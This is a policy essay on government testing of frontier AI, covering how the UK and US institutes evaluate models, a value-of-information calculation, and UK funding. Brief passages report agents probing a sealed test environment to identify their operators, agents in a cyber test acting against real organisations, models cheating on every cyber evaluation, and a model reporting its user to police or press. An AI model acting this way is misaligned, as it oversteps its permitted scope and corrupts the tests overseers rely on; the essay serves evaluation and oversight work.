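# Government expertise in testing frontier AI: the case for it at any level of risk, and the record of the UK and US institutes

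## What government testing of AI models involves

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Private companies build almost all of them, and a company's own staff know the most about what its new model can do. Since late 2023, a few governments have hired their own researchers to evaluate these models. Their evaluations are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards resist deliberate misuse. Pre-deployment testing is evaluation before the developer releases the model, and it requires either the developer's cooperation or a legal power to compel it.

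The United Kingdom and the United States each set up a testing body in November 2023. The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, and "UK AISI" fits both names. The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) was set up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and standards. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

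### The parts of state technical capacity

State technical capacity means the staff, computing power, model access and working methods that let a government judge AI systems for itself. These include secure facilities and a way to get findings to someone who can act on them.

Testing requires staff with a wide range of skills. Machine-learning researchers and engineers build the tests and the software that runs them. Biologists, chemists and security specialists write the questions, decide what counts as a correct answer, and probe the model by hand for things the automated tests missed.

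Computing power matters more than it did a few years ago, because testers now mostly examine agents, which are models that work through long tasks with software tools. Long tasks use a great many tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* estimated that a task that takes a skilled person an hour uses millions of tokens, and one that takes a week uses billions. The institute has checked this relationship only for hacking and software engineering, and individual tasks vary a good deal around the trend. Still, a testing body with a small computing budget will miss what a model can do on the longest tasks.

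Testers can have different levels of access to a model. A tester with an ordinary customer account sees what any customer sees, including refusals. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, lists what the institute's staff considered important for good testing: a version of the model that tries to help with any request, the ability to switch safeguards on and off and to train the model further on particular tasks, and regular technical discussions with the company's own evaluators.

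Secure facilities have to protect the developer's trade secrets and the testers' knowledge of how to get dangerous help out of a model. UK AISI gives each major company and each pre-deployment exercise a code name, and restricts access to named staff. The facilities also have to contain the model. In April 2026 the institute described an agent that, from inside a supposedly sealed test environment, worked out which organisation was running it and inferred the identity of a human operator. Later that year the institute disclosed a more serious incident, in which agents in a routine cyber test acted against real people and organisations. In October it described the security changes it had made and the work that remained.

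A testing institute can reach decision-makers through a person or a committee. Jade Leung has been the UK institute's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's AI Adviser at the same time, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In the US, CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, whose experts from across government work on AI and national security and give feedback on CAISI's tests.

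### One evaluation, step by step

Suppose a government wants to know whether a new model would help someone break into a company's network. The testing procedure below follows *Early lessons*, with later findings added where they change its account.

Testers begin by writing down a path to harm: who the attacker is, what stops that person today, and which skill in the model would remove the obstacle. This path shapes the test. For example, if the worry is an inexperienced attacker, the prompts should imitate an inexperienced user, perhaps by borrowing from recorded conversations. Ideally, testers also decide in advance what score would be alarming, though UK AISI described this as a long-term goal in 2024.

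Next the testers write the tasks. A common format in cyber testing is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the agent must find a string of text hidden in a target computer, so that software can score the result. Larger tests use a cyber range, a simulated network on which a model can attempt a whole attack without touching real systems. In biology and chemistry, testers cannot safely try the harmful act itself, so they use proxies, such as open-ended laboratory questions that a second model grades against an expert's marking guide. They then need evidence that the proxy tracks the real danger. The tasks should also be new to the model, since a model trained on the answers will look more capable than it is. For this reason, NIST's voluntary AI Technology Evaluation programme supplies unseen data, initially for image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety (Defense One,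 2026).

Testers should have all of this ready before the model arrives. UK AISI writes and reviews its methods and drafts its report in advance, because a company about to release a product may leave little time for testing. Under its 2024 plan, quick automated tests would take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. The most in-depth testing, with expert probing and sometimes trials with human volunteers, could take several weeks.

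Once the testers have the model, they try to draw out its best performance, a process called elicitation. They adjust the instructions, connect tools, add software that helps the model recover from errors, and let it try again. Repeated attempts can greatly raise the measured success rate. If a model solves a task one time in ten, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Real attempts often fail for the same reason, so the gain is usually smaller. The chance of at least one success matters to an attacker who can tell when an attempt has worked, but a business that needs the model to work every time will care about the 10% success rate on a single try.

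Test results also depend on how long each attempt can run. UK AISI estimates a model's "80% time horizon", the length of task, measured in skilled human time, that the model has an 80% chance of completing. For the most capable models on its narrow cyber tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million increased the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. The institute concluded that scores should be reported with the token budget used, and that a score still rising when the test stops is only a lower bound. A larger budget does not always help. On a healthcare benchmark, every model levelled off within its usual budget. Elicitation can also overstate a model's ability if testers tune their methods on the same tasks they later score, so they use separate sets of tasks for tuning and scoring.

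A raw score means little without something to compare it with. Testers may give the same tasks to earlier models or to people, choosing experts or novices depending on the attacker they have in mind. The most direct comparison is an uplift study, in which some volunteers work with the model and others with existing tools such as internet search. Such studies are slow and hard to design, so testers run them for a few questions and use cheaper automated tests to track the rest.

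Testers then have to read what the model did. The AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from October 2025, examined agents built on nine models across 71 capture-the-flag tasks. Each model attempted each task ten times, producing 6,390 transcripts, many of them as long as a novel. A good share of the failures had little to do with ability. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's misuse detector in 30%. Several often gave up on hard tasks. A tester who looked only at the pass rate would have recorded all of these as things the models could not do.

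Transcripts can also show that a model succeeded in a way the task's designers did not intend, which evaluators call cheating. NIST has warned that this could grow as models become more capable, and in July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported finding it in every one of its cyber capability evaluations. A success is therefore evidence of the skill only after someone has checked how the model achieved it. Failure is weak evidence of safety unless the testers tried hard to get the model to succeed.

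Finally, the testers report their findings to the developer so that it can repair weak safeguards. They also report to officials and sometimes to the public. They do not certify models as safe. UK AISI said in 2024 that the science was too young for that, and the methods have not fully settled since. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which sought comments on draft guidance until March 2026, described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

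### What public testers can add

Companies test their own models, which they know best, and non-profit groups such as METR and Apollo Research test them too. Governments' clearest contribution is classified knowledge. Judging whether a model gives useful help with a nuclear weapon requires knowing the right answer, and very few people outside government lawfully do. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives two American examples: the National Nuclear Security Administration tests Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks, and CAISI has worked with the national laboratories on chemical and biological tests that use classified data. Intelligence agencies also know which groups are trying to obtain which weapons, which helps in choosing the risks to test for.

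*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, goes further and argues that only government expertise and classified data allow a thorough assessment of weapons risks and novel security risks. This seems right for nuclear weapons and plausible for much of biology and chemistry. It is less convincing for hacking, where much of the expertise is outside government. For example, UK AISI did some of its work on token budgets with Irregular, a private company.

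Government testers also have no product to sell, which gives their results some credibility that a company's account of its own model lacks. But they answer to politicians, who have interests of their own.

### Capacity and regulatory power

A government can be able to test AI models without having the power to stop their release, or have that power without being able to test them. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration both tests cars, by crashing them into walls and analysing the data, and sets standards that manufacturers must meet. UK AISI and CAISI can test models and tell a developer that its safeguards are weak, but the developer decides what to do about it.

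A regulator can also have legal powers that exceed its expertise. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, questioned how the EU AI Office would spread its "scarce resources" across everything the law covers. This imbalance may be common. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published by the World Internet Conference, a China-based body, with international contributors, assessed 24 countries from public information and found most of them relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical safety and evaluation.

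### Voluntary access and its weakness

A testing body with no legal power to demand models has to ask developers for them. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that gave US AISI access to models before public release. CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* said this brought in all five major American labs, counting Microsoft but not Meta, which Egan and colleagues list among the leading five. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allow for testing in classified settings. In the UK, government memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere include commitments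 to work with UK AISI, according to the AI Security Institute.

OpenAI and Anthropic both said in September 2025 that, under these arrangements, the two government bodies had helped them find holes in their defences against misuse. But a company that agrees to share one model can decline to share the next, share it late, or hand over a more restricted version. Egan and colleagues point to incentives to do so. A developer that looks for problems and publishes them can seem more dangerous than a rival that keeps quiet. Anthropic drew criticism for disclosing that Claude Opus 4, when prompted to take initiative, would often try to report apparent wrongdoing by its user to the police or the press, though later tests found similar behaviour in other companies' models. Egan and colleagues also cite a report that one developer received legal advice against working with the government on weapons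 tests, because the results might expose it to liability or regulation.

RUSI (2026), a London defence think tank, studied outside access to closed models, whose developers do not publish the trained parameters. Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps* gives its central finding that access differs enormously between countries, companies and individual agreements, with no common framework for granting or withdrawing it. The US added more voluntary arrangements in 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a June order for voluntary government scrutiny of models before release, and a September accord in which six companies agreed to audits and third-party evaluations.

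### The disagreement about risk

People who follow this work disagree widely about how dangerous the models are. Some expect AI to behave like earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity or the internet. They think a skill shown in a test affects the world slowly, as organisations rearrange themselves to use it, which gives existing institutions time to correct the harms. Others think that AI could put mass-casualty weapons within reach of small groups, or that people could lose control of highly capable systems, with irreversible damage. Some of the people building the technology have voiced such fears. In 2015 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, called AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and in 2023 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, told a Senate committee that it could enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. Many positions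 lie in between. The World Internet Conference treats crime, false information and failures in critical systems as the pressing concerns, and says that the conditions which could trigger a catastrophe remain "insufficiently understood". Much of the disagreement is about how quickly test performance becomes real-world ability, whether defences improve as fast as attacks, and whether a first serious failure would leave time to recover.

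## The argument that the expertise pays whether risk is low or high

People who disagree about how dangerous AI is have given governments some of the same advice. One example is a joint statement from November 2025, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Some of its signatories wrote *AI 2027* and expect AI to radically transform the world within about a decade. Two others, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expect gradual change. They all agreed that building technical expertise inside government helps, and that governments can play a role in evaluating models, especially where national security is at stake.

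Their agreement does not show that the advice is right, but three separate arguments support it. First, tests help a government decide what to do when it does not know how dangerous a model is. Second, expertise takes years to build, so a government has to start before it needs the expertise. Third, people who can test AI can also help a government buy and adopt it, set standards and judge foreign models, even if AI never threatens a catastrophe. These arguments rest on different assumptions and hold over different ranges of risk.

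### Tests as a help in deciding

A government that does not know whether a new model is dangerous can make two serious mistakes, leaving a dangerous model alone or restricting a safe one. People who think the danger is small tend to worry more about needless restrictions, while people who think it is large tend to worry more about inaction. Good tests make both mistakes less likely, so both groups have a reason to want them.

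The policy writer Dean Ball fears needless restrictions but supports government testing. In March 2025, with the future of US AISI in doubt under the new Trump administration, he argued in Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute* that the government should keep the institute and give it more money. He thought that the Biden administration had stretched the term "AI safety" much too far, and that onerous restrictions on models could backfire even if the risk of catastrophe were real. He also accepted that a model with dangerous capabilities might not change much, at least quickly, since technology takes time to spread and bioterrorism is surprisingly rare. But he thought that measuring such risks was obviously a job for government. OpenAI had just reported that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, and Ball argued that anyone who called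 this science fiction should explain why the company was wrong or lying.

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) made a similar argument about what a US state should do in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. They noted that experts disagree about the probability of severe harm, and recommended policies that generate evidence to inform later decisions.

Narayanan and Kapoor partly support this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They make reducing uncertainty a policy goal in its own right, and they include "increasing technical expertise in government" among "no regret" policies, which they expect to help even if their own view of AI turns out to be wrong. They endorse expertise only briefly, in a list that also includes AI literacy and international cooperation. They also say that approaches that rely on establishing risks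 in advance suit AI poorly, because the risks are so hard to ascertain before deployment. Their support for expertise is therefore firmer than any support for pre-deployment testing as a main line of defence.

The joint statement contains two further reasons for caution about tests. Its signatories all expected AI systems to remain misaligned, or behave in ways people did not intend, and evaluations often to miss it. They also disagreed about what a good score means. Narayanan and Kapoor think a model could outperform human experts on a benchmark of software engineering tasks and still be unable to replace software engineers. The *AI 2027* team accepts that there is a gap between scores and real-world usefulness, but thinks it is smaller. The two groups could therefore draw different conclusions from the same testers' results.

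### A worked example with invented numbers

The value of information is how much better a government can expect its decision to be if it sees a test result first. A simple calculation shows how much this value depends on the quality of the test.

Suppose a new model will cause £100 billion of harm with probability *p*, rules costing £10 billion would prevent all of it, and testing the model costs £66 million. These figures are invented, but the cost of testing is of the same order as the $84 million a year that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wants Congress to give CAISI.

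Without a test, the government can either do nothing, at an expected cost of £100*p* billion, or impose the rules, at a cost of £10 billion. It chooses whichever is cheaper, so its expected cost in billions of pounds is min(100*p*, 10). The two options cost the same when *p* is 10%, so the government should do nothing below that and impose the rules above it.

A perfect test would let the government impose the rules only when the model is dangerous. Its expected cost falls to 10*p*, so the test is worth

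min(100*p*, 10) − 10*p*.

When *p* is below 10%, a perfect test is worth £90*p* billion, which exceeds the £0.066 billion cost of testing once *p* is above about 0.07%. When *p* is above 10%, the test is worth £(10 − 10*p*) billion, which exceeds the cost until *p* reaches about 99.3%. A perfect test is therefore worth more than it costs at almost any level of risk.

Now suppose that the test catches 70% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, and that the government imposes the rules whenever the test flags a model. If the model is dangerous, there is a 70% chance that the government pays £10 billion for the rules and a 30% chance that the country suffers the £100 billion harm, for an average of 7 + 30 = £37 billion. If the model is safe, there is a 10% chance of paying for needless rules, for an average of £1 billion. The expected cost is

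37*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = 1 + 36*p*.

The test is now worth min(100*p*, 10) − (1 + 36*p*), which is 64*p* − 1 when *p* is below 10% and 9 − 36*p* when it is above. The test repays its cost of 0.066 only when *p* is between about 1.7% and 25%.

The table gives the value of each test before subtracting the £66 million.

| Chance of harm | Best choice without a test | Value of the perfect test | Value of the imperfect test |
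|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | No rules | £45 million | Nothing |
| 1% | No rules | £900 million | Nothing |
| 5% | No rules | £4.5 billion | £2.2 billion |
| 10% | Either | £9 billion | £5.4 billion |
| 20% | Rules | £8 billion | £1.8 billion |
| 30% | Rules | £7 billion | Nothing |

The imperfect test is worth nothing when its result wouldn't change what the government should do. When the chance of harm is 1%, a model that the test flags has only a 6.6% chance of being dangerous. That is below the 10% at which the rules are justified, so the government should not impose them. When the chance of harm is 30%, even a model that passes has a 12.5% chance of being dangerous, so the government should impose the rules whatever the result.

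Whether testing is worthwhile here depends heavily on its accuracy and hardly at all on its price. Even a free test with the same error rates would help only if the risk were between about 1.6% and 25%. A £66 million test that caught 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flagged 5% of safe ones would be worth its cost at any risk from about 0.7% to 51%. It is hard to know how accurate real evaluations are, because the worst harms they try to predict have not happened, so nobody can check the predictions.

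Narayanan and Kapoor would object to this calculation. They argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no sound basis, because there is no set of similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. Forecasters therefore rely on personal judgment, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. The costs and benefits of each policy, they add, are just as uncertain, sometimes even in direction. This seems a fair criticism of anyone who uses the calculation to decide how much to regulate. It matters less for a very good test, which is worthwhile at nearly every value of *p*, so the government does not need to know the right one. But the imperfect test is worthwhile only if *p* lies between 1.7% and 25%, and a government whose advisers' estimates differ by orders of magnitude cannot tell whether it does.

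The claim that testing is worthwhile at any level of risk therefore depends on either very good tests or another reason to employ the testers. If the risk is so high that the government would act whatever the tests found, it will still need people who know how to act, and it may not have time to find them. If the risk is very low, the testers have to be useful for something else.

### Building expertise before the need

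*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends that governments avoid heavy regulation of AI for now while building the ability to regulate it well later. It assumes there is a real possibility that AI will bring a change at least as large as the industrial revolution within ten years, and that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to manage them. It also assumes that a technology with such large military uses will eventually require some government oversight, and that the institutions needed for that oversight take years to build.

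They therefore argue that a government cannot wait for proof of danger, because it takes time to recruit scarce experts, arrange secure testing and design legal powers flexible enough to remain useful. If it starts only when the risks are unmistakable, it will probably be too late for a proportionate response. So they want governments to hire more top experts than their present work requires, as a reserve. They also value evaluations partly as practice, since an agency that tests today's models learns how to test the next ones and share the results securely.

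The Institute for Progress reached a similar view from a narrower concern. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. The institute found good evidence that companies are automating this research quickly, but much less evidence about how far it would speed up progress or how dangerous that would be. It still wanted the government to prepare, in part because political backlash could otherwise produce badly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres. Fist, Khan and colleagues say in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, the shorter version of the same work, that they are not certain the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides, partly because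 a government might carry it out badly.

The worry about backlash gives people who think the risk is low their own reason to want expert officials. The public can become alarmed about a small danger, and a government without technical staff is poorly placed to show that the danger is small. Winter and Bullock make the related point that the better informed a government is, the less heavy-handed it will have to be in an emergency.

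Judging by the UK and US institutes, a determined government that experts want to work for may need only a year or two to assemble a good testing team. Winter and Bullock do point out that private pay can exceed government salaries by orders of magnitude, and that hiring in the US government is slow and outdated. But Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that both institutes had by most accounts staffed themselves ably, and in his newsletter he credited US AISI with outstanding technical talent and working agreements with the companies after about a year of studying these risks. A year or two is still a long time in this field, and a government that began in an emergency would be competing with companies and other governments for the same people. A government can also lose a team much faster than it can build one. Ball warned that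 if the administration closed US AISI, it would have to recreate the same ability elsewhere with almost no gap, which he doubted was worth the trouble.

This argument does not cover every level of risk. Winter and Bullock concede that their policies "would mostly be redundant" if AI progress levels off and it becomes clear that transformative systems are not coming. They still favor the policies because they think the stakes are high enough to justify a measure's cost even if it has a 95% chance of achieving nothing. They would have governments spend almost without limit. That conclusion depends heavily on their first assumption, which they say is beyond the scope of their essay to defend.

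The case for a modest institute rests on a much weaker assumption. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a government starts three years early and spends £66 million a year, or about £200 million. If there is a 10% chance that it will need the team in that time, being ready has to save £2 billion for the early start to break even. If the chance is 1%, it has to save £20 billion. Many people who think catastrophe unlikely could believe that being ready would save £2 billion, and some could believe it would save £20 billion, but someone who puts the chance of needing the team close to zero should not accept either figure as enough to justify the early start.

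### Uses that do not depend on catastrophe

In his newsletter, Ball asks the reader to imagine a hospital's chief technology officer who wants to buy an AI system to update health records and handle other routine paperwork. The system might also operate a computer much as a person does, and the officer needs to know how reliably it does this work. The state's hospital regulator has issued guidance, but it amounts to telling the hospital to do a good job and write a report on how it will do so. Neither the hospital nor the regulator knows what a good job means.

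Ball thinks much of AI policy is in this position. Regulators cannot write measurable requirements because they do not know how to measure what they want, and businesses respond with long documents because they cannot tell what would satisfy the regulator. He cites an estimate that this kind of compliance in the European Union adds 5% to 17% to what companies spend on using AI. Good tests would let the hospital compare products and let the regulator name a standard that a product either meets or does not.

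He wanted US AISI to publish free software for building tests of AI agents, issue guidance for people who write such tests, and perhaps pay for tests in selected industries. He did not expect it to write tests for every industry. This work needs no regulatory powers, and it would be just as useful if AI never helped anyone build a weapon.

Government testing of frontier AI has a precedent at NIST, which has tested facial recognition software since 2017, according to Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025). Developers submit their algorithms voluntarily, and NIST ranks them by how accurately they identify people of different sexes, ages and racial backgrounds, which lets buyers compare them. The Brookings commentary calls existential risk "speculative and distracting" but still recommends that Congress make the US institute permanent, partly because unreliable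 models would drive customers away from American companies.

Governments also buy AI, and staff who can test it depend less on the vendor's sales presentation. The Niskanen Center's *AI in Government* warns that vendors often oversell their systems, and that officials under pressure to "use AI" may buy a product before they have identified the problem it should solve. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* found that AI use was concentrated in a handful of large agencies, and that a shortage of skilled staff was one of the things slowing its spread. An institute that cost £66 million a year would cover its costs if its advice saved 1% on £6.6 billion of purchases, though purchasing officials would have to ask for that advice and take it.

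A government may also want to know how good a foreign model is and whether it is safe to use. In early 2025 the security firm Enkrypt AI reported that R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was more likely than comparable American models to produce malicious code and other harmful material. Brookings called this a public service to companies thinking of building R1 into their products. CAISI's later evaluations of Chinese models are the main example of a government doing such work itself.

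The Institute for Progress makes this kind of reasoning a formal requirement. It proposes that any measure to address automated AI research should "impose low costs, or deliver clear benefits" even if that research and its risks prove unlikely. It thinks that building state capacity meets this requirement, because the government would gain a better understanding of a variety of AI risks in any case. But much of the benefit that would remain if automated research proved unlikely consists of managing other AI risks, such as cyberattacks. Someone who thinks that all of these risks are small would need benefits more like those to Ball's hospital.

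These everyday uses also support only part of the institutes' work. The software for running an agent through a long task, and the practice of reading transcripts to see why it failed, would be useful for testing agents on both hacking and hospital paperwork. A hospital would have little use for expertise in dangerous viruses or facilities for classified work. If the risk of catastrophe were negligible, the case for a measurement body like those NIST has run for other technologies would still be good, but the case for the institutes' most secret and expensive parts would be weaker.

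A wider remit also has drawbacks. A commenter on Ball's post thought that a narrowly focused institute was more likely to succeed, and that existing regulators should pay for tests in most industries. Ball had similarly complained that the Biden administration's definition of AI safety was too broad to put into practice.

### Could private evaluators do the work?

Ball himself has made much of the case for leaving this to private bodies. In his paper on private governance, he argues that government agencies are slow to adopt new technology, and that it is hard to see how anyone could govern AI without using AI. He thinks legislatures underfund even work that both parties support. His example is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls on advanced chips with too little money and outdated computer systems. Companies may also hesitate to share sensitive information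 with an agency that could use it against them. He would prefer several private bodies to compete in certifying AI developers, with certified developers receiving some protection from lawsuits.

But in Ball's scheme the government authorises and oversees these private bodies. He also says a good system should encourage developers to give the government their models to test for national security risks before release. Winter and Bullock reply that every serious proposal for private governance relies on a competent public office to decide which private bodies are fit for the job, and an office without technical staff could not judge that.

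This seems to refute the claim that private evaluators make state expertise unnecessary, but it doesn't settle how much testing the state should do itself. An office that checks the work of outside evaluators and runs only the tests that need classified knowledge could be much smaller than one that tries to test everything.

### Is testing a step towards licensing?

Some people would welcome the tests if they could be sure that testing wouldn't lead to further intervention. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan describe how a government could slide from mild measures to severe ones. If it restricted what companies release, to keep a dangerous capability out of the wrong hands, the restriction would soon stop working, because open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, match the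 best closed models within months. The government would then have to limit open-weight models as well, and perhaps require a licence for each new release. It could end up controlling what companies and researchers may publish. Kapoor and Narayanan want people who favour strong intervention to say in advance where they would stop.

They do not object to testing itself. They consider voluntary evaluations before release relatively mild, and think these could give defenders more time to prepare. Ball took a similar view of US AISI, whose lack of regulatory powers removed most, but not all, of his political worries about it. Winter and Bullock reply that an agency gains no power to forbid things by hiring experts and running evaluations, and that elected politicians should supervise any agency that has such power. The Institute for Progress rules out measures that would create a regulatory apparatus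 likely to be misused.

Governments can also overreach without any testing body, and better-informed officials might be more restrained than frightened ones. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that passed was much narrower.

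These replies weaken the objection but do not remove it. A promise that an institute has no regulatory powers does not bind the next government, and a licensing system is easier to set up when the tests and staff already exist. In the worked example, if the institute's existence raised the chance of needless rules costing £10 billion by two-thirds of a percentage point, the expected cost would equal that of the institute itself. If its advice lowered the chance by the same amount, the expected saving alone would cover the institute's cost. It is hard to say which is more likely. People who think licensing would be very harmful have good reason to want legal limits on what the institute can become, which is a smaller demand than having no institute.

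### Can a government keep up?

Governments have a discouraging record with new technology. *The AI Adoption Gap* argues that the US government trails the private sector in using AI and will probably fall further behind, partly because it has so few technical staff. Kapoor and Narayanan say that procedures and veto points accumulated over decades have left the American state much less able to get things done.

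Caputo describes how rules in particular go out of date. Many laws on frontier AI cover models based on the amount of computing used to train them, on the assumption that greater capability comes from larger training runs. When companies find other ways to reach the same capability, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers, the threshold may miss the models that matter. His remedies include strengthening the capacity of regulators. This seems right, because a threshold written into law stays the same until someone changes it, and a government needs people who can notice that it has stopped working.

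Government testers also need only measure models well enough to improve a decision, which is easier than building them as well as the companies do. The UK and US institutes hired good people, at least in their early years, which suggests that governments can do this. The Institute for Progress would go further and place CAISI's staff inside the companies to follow major research projects and see how the companies use their models internally.

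This objection can still apply to a particular institute. In the worked example, if the testers fell behind and caught only 30% of dangerous models instead of 70%, their work would be worth its cost only if the chance of harm was between about 3.8% and 12.4%. They could also do harm by reassuring people who ought to worry. Whether an institute can keep up depends on its budget, its salaries and its access to models, all of which can change within a year or two.

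### Results that change no decision

By definition, a test result has no value as information if it would not change anyone's decision. This is why the imperfect test is worth nothing in half the rows of the table. It is also awkward for UK AISI and CAISI, because neither can stop a company from releasing a model.

The best reply is that test findings can inform decisions other than whether to permit a release. Developers can repair weak safeguards, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have said that the two institutes helped them find some. Software companies can fix vulnerabilities before a new hacking ability spreads. Ministers can warn the public or spend more on defence, and the UK institute's cyber tests in 2026 are the main evidence on whether such findings lead to action. A reassuring result can be just as useful if it persuades a worried government to drop rules it would otherwise have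 imposed. In the worked example, all the value of testing comes from dropping such rules once the chance of harm is above 10%.

Each of these replies depends on the test result reaching someone who can act on it in time. The Institute for Progress therefore wants CAISI to have a direct line to a senior official in the White House or the cabinet, and considers CAISI's autonomy more important than its size. If nobody can act on a test's result, the objection stands for that test. Winter and Bullock would point out that the staff still got some practice, but that alone is a poor reason to keep paying for tests that nobody uses.

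## The UK institute's money, staff and mandate since 2023

### From taskforce to institute

In May 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. The executives agreed to let a team of government experts test their newest models before release, according to the ПульсХаб feature *Внутри смелого эксперимента Великобритании в области безопасности искусственного интеллекта* (2025). The feature misdates a later American agreement by a year, so its details need some caution.

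The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* describes a Frontier AI Taskforce that had spent four months building a team to evaluate frontier models. On 2 November 2023, at the end of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak made the taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute. Ian Hogarth stayed on as chair. The institute was to test models before and after release for risks ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely.

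Several things probably helped the institute hire quickly. It started with £100 million of public money, as ПульсХаб reports, so it could make offers before it had results to show. It recruited well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who presumably made it easier to attract others. Its researchers could also examine unreleased models from several rival developers, which no single company could offer. The Prime Minister's personal interest gave applicants some reason to think ministers would read their findings.

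By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, some before release, and had published free testing software that companies and other governments were using. According to the same article, it was less clear that any of this had made AI safer. At that time the institute rarely published its results or revealed whether the companies had acted on them.

Pay was a harder problem, because even a well-funded institute can't simply outbid private companies. Suppose, for illustration, that it spends £30 million a year on staff. It can employ 200 people at £150,000 each, but only 60 if it has to pay £500,000 to compete with the companies. So it depends on people who will accept less money for the sake of the work. If the companies stopped sharing their models, or ministers stopped listening, the institute would find both recruitment and testing harder.

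### What the funding figures cover

Press reports often give two figures for the institute's funding. Mint, for example, says it received £240 million in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million. Both figures are right but cover different years.

The best source is a table of research budgets from the institute's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT (2025) lists £66 million for the institute in the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million a year for the four years from 2026/27 to 2029/30. The £240 million is the total for those four years, so it excludes the £66 million.

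| Funding | Amount | Years covered |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up money, 2023 | £100 million | Not stated |
| Budget for 2025/26 | £66 million | One year |
| Spending Review, June 2025 | £240 million | Four years, 2026/27 to 2029/30 |
| Budget, October 2026 | £120 million extra | Not stated |

The 2025 settlement cut the institute's annual budget by 9% before inflation, to £60 million. If prices rise by 2% a year, that sum will buy in 2029/30 what about £55 million bought in 2025/26. This would be a real-terms cut of 16%. In the UK government's *Spending Review 2025* (2025), the Treasury told departments to make a similar cut to their administration budgets, of at least 16% in real terms over the same period.

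DSIT's total research budget was growing in real terms. Of the nine organisations and programmes in its table, only the institute and the UK's contributions to EU programmes were due to receive less in 2029/30 than in 2025/26. DSIT says in a footnote that the institute's funding reflects "planned activity to maintain current operations". It also warns that all the figures are a guide and that it may move money between programmes, so the institute's actual spending may differ.

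The settlement did give the institute an unusually long planning period. The Spending Review fixed day-to-day budgets only until 2028/29, but the institute's allocation runs until 2029/30, as capital budgets do. This matters because the institute has to persuade researchers to leave better-paid jobs.

### The October 2026 Budget

The Chancellor, John Healey, announced an AI package on 24 October 2026, ahead of his Budget on the 28th. It includes an additional £120 million for the institute to spend on testing, research and developing technical standards (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

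The Treasury did not say how many years this money covers, although the same announcement spreads £23 million for a new AI Economics Institute over three years. If the £120 million covers the three years from 2027/28 to 2029/30, it adds £40 million a year and raises the annual budget to £100 million. If the institute is to spend it in two years, the budget rises to £120 million and then drops back to £60 million. Either way, the total for the four years of the settlement rises by half, from £240 million to £360 million.

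The rest of the package went mostly to new bodies. The largest item was £165 million for biosecurity, including £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. Another £60 million went to a National Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents to defend British networks, and £70 million to a centre that will find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the technology trade association techUK, puts the AI security measures at more than £415 million, the sum of these three items and the institute's £120 million. Professional Security (2026) also lists £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents go rogue.

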